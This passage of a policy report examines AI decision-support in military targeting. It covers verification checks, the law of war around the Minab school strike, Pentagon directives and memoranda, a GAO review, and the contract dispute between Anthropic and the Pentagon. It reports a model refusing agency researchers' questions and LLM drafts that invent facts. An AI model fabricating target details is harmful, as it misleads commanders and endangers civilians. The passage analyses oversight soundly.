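Staff often have those days when the target is a fixed site. Albergotti reports that the Minab compound was probably on a target list that American staff had compiled over decades. Staff can trace sources and search for contrary evidence long before a war. They then need to repeat only the checks that go out of date, mainly those of current imagery and the presence of civilians. At half an hour per target, 21 people could repeat them for 1,000 targets in two 12-hour days.

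A missile launcher about to fire is a harder case, because delay can also get people killed. American intelligence standards already allow for limited time. Under ODNI's ICD 203, analysts apply the standards to suit a product's purpose and production timeline, and ICD 206 lets them send out an urgent product without full sourcing if they reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. That is reasonable for a briefing on a foreign election, but if a strike was a mistake, sourcing that arrives afterward can only help explain it.

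A force could scale the checks as follows:

| Use of the output | Time usually available | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|
| Background reading, ideas to explore | Minutes | AI label, dates, a few citations |
| Assessment that others will rely on | Hours | Also trace every claim, search for contrary evidence and keep a log |
| Planned attack on a fixed site | Days or longer | All checks, with imagery and civilian presence rechecked in the last 24 to 48 hours |
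| Moving target that poses no immediate threat | Minutes to hours | Live view, independent source, legal and civilian-harm review, named approver; wait if any is missing |
| Immediate defence against an attack | Seconds to minutes | Direct observation and the rules of engagement; no reliance on an unchecked LLM draft; full review afterwards |

Following the fourth row will mean losing some opportunities to strike. A vehicle that really is carrying missiles may drive away while staff look for a second source. A commander who accepts that loss does so because a rule that allowed a strike without a second source would also apply to the black pickup, the water tanker and the aid worker's car.

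The trade-off may be smaller than it looks. Crootof reports that as the rate of civilian harm in American special operations fell, the share of successful missions rose. This is only a correlation, and better intelligence could explain both trends. Still, a strike on the wrong building can harm civilians and also wastes a weapon. The Joint Chiefs' targeting standards warn that a failure of due diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions" (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

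Scaling also creates a risk, because outputs move between uses. As the ship case showed, a chatbot's answer can become the basis for an operation. It may then have moved from the first row of the table to the third or fourth, having passed only the checks for the first. The label should therefore state which checks the output has passed, and the software should prevent the output from being attached to a target folder until somebody has completed the remaining checks.

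## What do law and policy require, and are the requirements met?

The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets but doesn't prescribe particular checks. The main rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions), requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. This duty falls on people, so it is the same whether they learned of the target from a scout, a database or a language model.

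### The duty to verify, and doubt

Article 52 of the same treaty defines a military objective by its contribution to military action and the advantage that attacking it would bring "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building's past use as a barracks therefore doesn't make it a lawful target. If attackers doubt whether a school, house or similar place has a military use, they must presume that it doesn't.

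The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt were enough, almost every attack would be illegal, so lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the available information. A model's estimate that a house is 75 percent likely to be military can inform that judgement if somebody has checked the model's calibration, but no percentage makes a target lawful by itself.

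The United States never ratified the protocol. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, argues that the definition of a military objective and the duty to verify are also part of customary law, which binds states that haven't joined the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a March 2026 statement, takes the same view of verification and adds that attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

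The American position on doubt has moved closer to the treaty. Earlier editions of the Pentagon's law-of-war manual denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. Since 2023, the manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. But a database entry listing a site as a "naval facility" counts as such information, so a wrong entry can remove the protection from a school. According to Just Security, the United States also considers an attack lawful if the attackers reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military.

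### What is feasible when the commander sets the pace

Many states define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Just Security likewise says that the standard depends on the time and resources available. But a commander partly controls both.

The 20 reviewers in the earlier example could properly review only 480 of 1,000 targets in a day. But the commander could attack those that passed review and leave the rest for later. Article 57 applies to planning as well as the final decision, so it should cover the choice of how many targets to attack at once. Otherwise a commander could reduce the duty by setting a tighter deadline.

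The best argument for speed is that enemy launchers that survive the first day may fire on the second. That can justify a brief review of launchers, but it does little to justify a brief review of a building that poses no urgent threat, especially when the attacker chooses when the war starts.

Software can also make more checks feasible. If a program can compare every target record with recent imagery in minutes, a commander can hardly claim there was no time to do it. Palantir built a tool to re-review targets after the Minab strike, so the same mistake would be harder to excuse in the next campaign.

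### Was the Minab strike unlawful?

Just Security divides the legal analysis into three questions: whether the strike broke the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally responsible. On the first question, it finds the use of years-old data hard to reconcile with the duty to verify. The site was fixed, and unclassified satellite images showed that it had been converted to a school. If the staff failed to take feasible steps to check the site, that failure was itself a violation, separate from hitting a civilian building.

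The good-faith defence is stronger for an officer at Central Command than for the military as a whole. The officer may reasonably have believed an entry in the target data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, but one of the military's own analysts had recorded the change in 2019.

Just Security also counts three impacts, while some other accounts count two, and reports that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. Whether the attackers in this case breached that duty depends partly on whether anyone could have reassessed the target before the later missiles hit.

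Whether the strike was a war crime depends on what the attackers knew and intended. The UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. A precise strike can still be indiscriminate in law, because the term includes attacks not directed at a specific military objective.

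Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* reports that, according to the mission, American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not verify it sufficiently. The mission considered this reckless, not merely negligent, because the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

Just Security's analysis, which relied on the preliminary American inquiry, had reached a different conclusion. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, prosecutors generally must prove intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting process appeared to have known that the building was a school. The United States has not joined that treaty either. However, Human Rights Watch says serious violations committed recklessly can be war crimes, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness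 in cases of attacks on civilians.

The disagreement is therefore partly about law and partly about evidence. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and neither press account of the mission's report identifies anyone who was aware of it. Every targeting staff knows that old records can be wrong, but that general knowledge is weaker evidence of awareness than a warning about this school would be. The Pentagon's unreleased report might show whether anyone received such a warning.

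The mission's findings are not legally binding. The White House replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school intentionally. None of these statements addresses whether American forces did enough to verify the target.

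Just Security considers American military law more promising for holding individuals responsible. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice covers negligent dereliction of duty and doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hit a school. But it applies only to uniformed service members, so it wouldn't cover a civilian analyst who failed to update a record. Just Security also says that the law requires a publicly disclosed investigation. The rules it cites clearly support a duty to investigate, but they support a duty to publish less strongly.

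### Why Directive 3000.09 may not cover a target list

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many such systems need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

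When a language model ranks sixty air-defence sites, an officer still selects the target and orders the strike, so the model can fall outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on the decision. The directive does mention software that identifies possible targets for operators or sets priorities among selected ones, but as a function of semi-autonomous weapons, most of which don't need the senior approvals. A separate platform such as Maven may not count as part of a weapon.

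Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the definitions. A broader definition would not solve the problem by itself, because one that covered every program that influences a strike would include weather-forecasting software and spreadsheets. A more practical test would be whether the software proposes, ranks or describes a particular target.

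The military also approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a person initiates them. The chapter says that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems, but also that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

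The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true today and still conflict with the future the doctrine describes. The revised doctrine also includes new material on reducing civilian harm. But the latest public version dates from 2018, and the military has revised it at least twice since, so outsiders can't fully compare what a staff did in the Iran war with the doctrine in force at the time.

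### The January strategy and the rules for intelligence agencies

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 set the 30-day deadline for adopting leading models and created a Barrier Removal Board. The board can waive requirements that do not come from statutes, which Kane and Chaudhry explain include requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. It can't waive the law of war, but it could waive an internal test that would have shown a commander that a model generates made-up coordinates.

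Thirty days may be enough for a test. Eight people with little other work could finish the 300-case test described earlier in 19 working days. But several suppliers release new models throughout the year. Kane and Chaudhry think that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. The department also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not reported on their status.

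On 5 June, President Trump issued AI rules for the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

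Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says the memorandum shifts the priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for AI safety and provides no money for the work. The first objection is too strong, because the memorandum gave the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. But they have to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn what tests a model had to pass.

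The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That presumably includes a 2024 framework that barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning to readers. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. Both rules were still formally in force in the spring of 2026, when the false report about the Chinese ship circulated. The intelligence agencies' own standards for sourcing and citing AI remain, but they are narrower.

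### Ten projects and three officials

On 14 October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare look at whether AI projects follow the Pentagon's own principles. It surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 projects under development. Some of the ten identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR article, gives the main results:

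| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Projects with requirements not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Filled posts in the office that helps teach the tenets | 3 of 10 |

The six tenets come from a 2021 memo and cover matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the department had signalled that the tenets should be implemented, but that the memo is not a formal instruction. A project can therefore depart from them without breaking a binding rule.

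Ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 12 and 74 percent. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The six teams that identified risks may have been the more careful ones, since a team that never looks for risks won't report any.

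The staffing figure is more worrying because it affects every project. Three people would have more than 100 projects each, and the GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other posts. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, which were to address the understaffing and define the oversight office's responsibilities more clearly. It had not carried them out by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report came out. Defence Secretary Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

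### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The best-known dispute over military AI is about who sets the limits on its use. The Pentagon wanted its contract with Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from defence work.

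The Pentagon argues that the law and the chain of command should determine what the military does, and that a supplier should not be able to veto an operation. A model that refuses a task in the middle of a battle could get people killed. Anthropic argues that some lawful uses are still unsafe because today's models are not reliable enough for them. Neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 bans fully autonomous weapons outright, and the Pentagon can change the directive. A contract that allows any lawful use would therefore allow more uses whenever the rules became looser.

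The two exceptions would not have prevented the errors most relevant to this report. They allowed the military to use Claude to summarise intelligence or rank targets for an officer to approve, and the military reportedly used it for both in Iran.

The Pentagon based its designation on two statutes, and the courts have reached opposite results. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully under the first, a military procurement law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law requires the supplier to have a bad motive, and that the judge found none. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

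The majority accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that the second law doesn't require one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the decision depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that the second law also requires malicious intent.

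The case is not over. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court sometimes does this, but estimating the chance would also require counting the requests it refused.

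As reported, neither ruling depended on how often Claude gets facts wrong. The appeals court treated refusals as a form of unreliability, which is reasonable because a staff can't base its plans on a tool that may stop working. But a model that always answers can fail as badly by inventing a cargo or marking a school as a target.

The Pentagon has since cleared several other suppliers for classified work. It is now less vulnerable to one company's decisions, but a supplier's limits are a weaker safeguard because the Pentagon can replace a company that objects. The June memorandum goes further by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act in ways inconsistent with its policies, and to ensure that no company can disable a system or materially change it without government approval. A military user has good reason to want that protection, but a supplier that discovers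 a dangerous fault would need approval before changing the model, so contracts should set out a fast way to get it.

### The defence bill and international rules

Congress could turn some of these policies into law through the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October 2026 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The proposals to force the release of the Minab report would help Congress learn what went wrong, but they would not establish how staff should verify future targets.

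The bill's future is uncertain. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expects Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, which is in dispute. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. If Congress hasn't passed the bill by then, it lapses and the new Congress has to start again. Jack Reed, one of the senators who asked for an investigation of the ship case, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

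International rules specific to decision-support systems are mostly voluntary. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration, since endorsed by dozens of states, that expressly includes decision support in its definition of military AI. It calls for testing and for training that reduces automation bias, but no state can enforce it. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use, which include reliability and traceability, are also a non-binding policy commitment. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Years of UN talks in Geneva have concentrated on autonomous weapons.

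Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether this includes software that recommends targets. A sensible reading would include a system that regularly influences whom a force attacks, because a review limited to the missile would miss the part most likely to cause a strike on the wrong building.

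Whichever reading prevails, Article 57 binds nearly all NATO members by treaty. NATO's military headquarters now uses Maven, so an American staff might send an ally a target description that a language model drafted. The allied commander would have to do everything feasible to verify it before attacking. Without access to the original reports and the model's log, the ally may be able to do little more than ask the Americans whether they checked.
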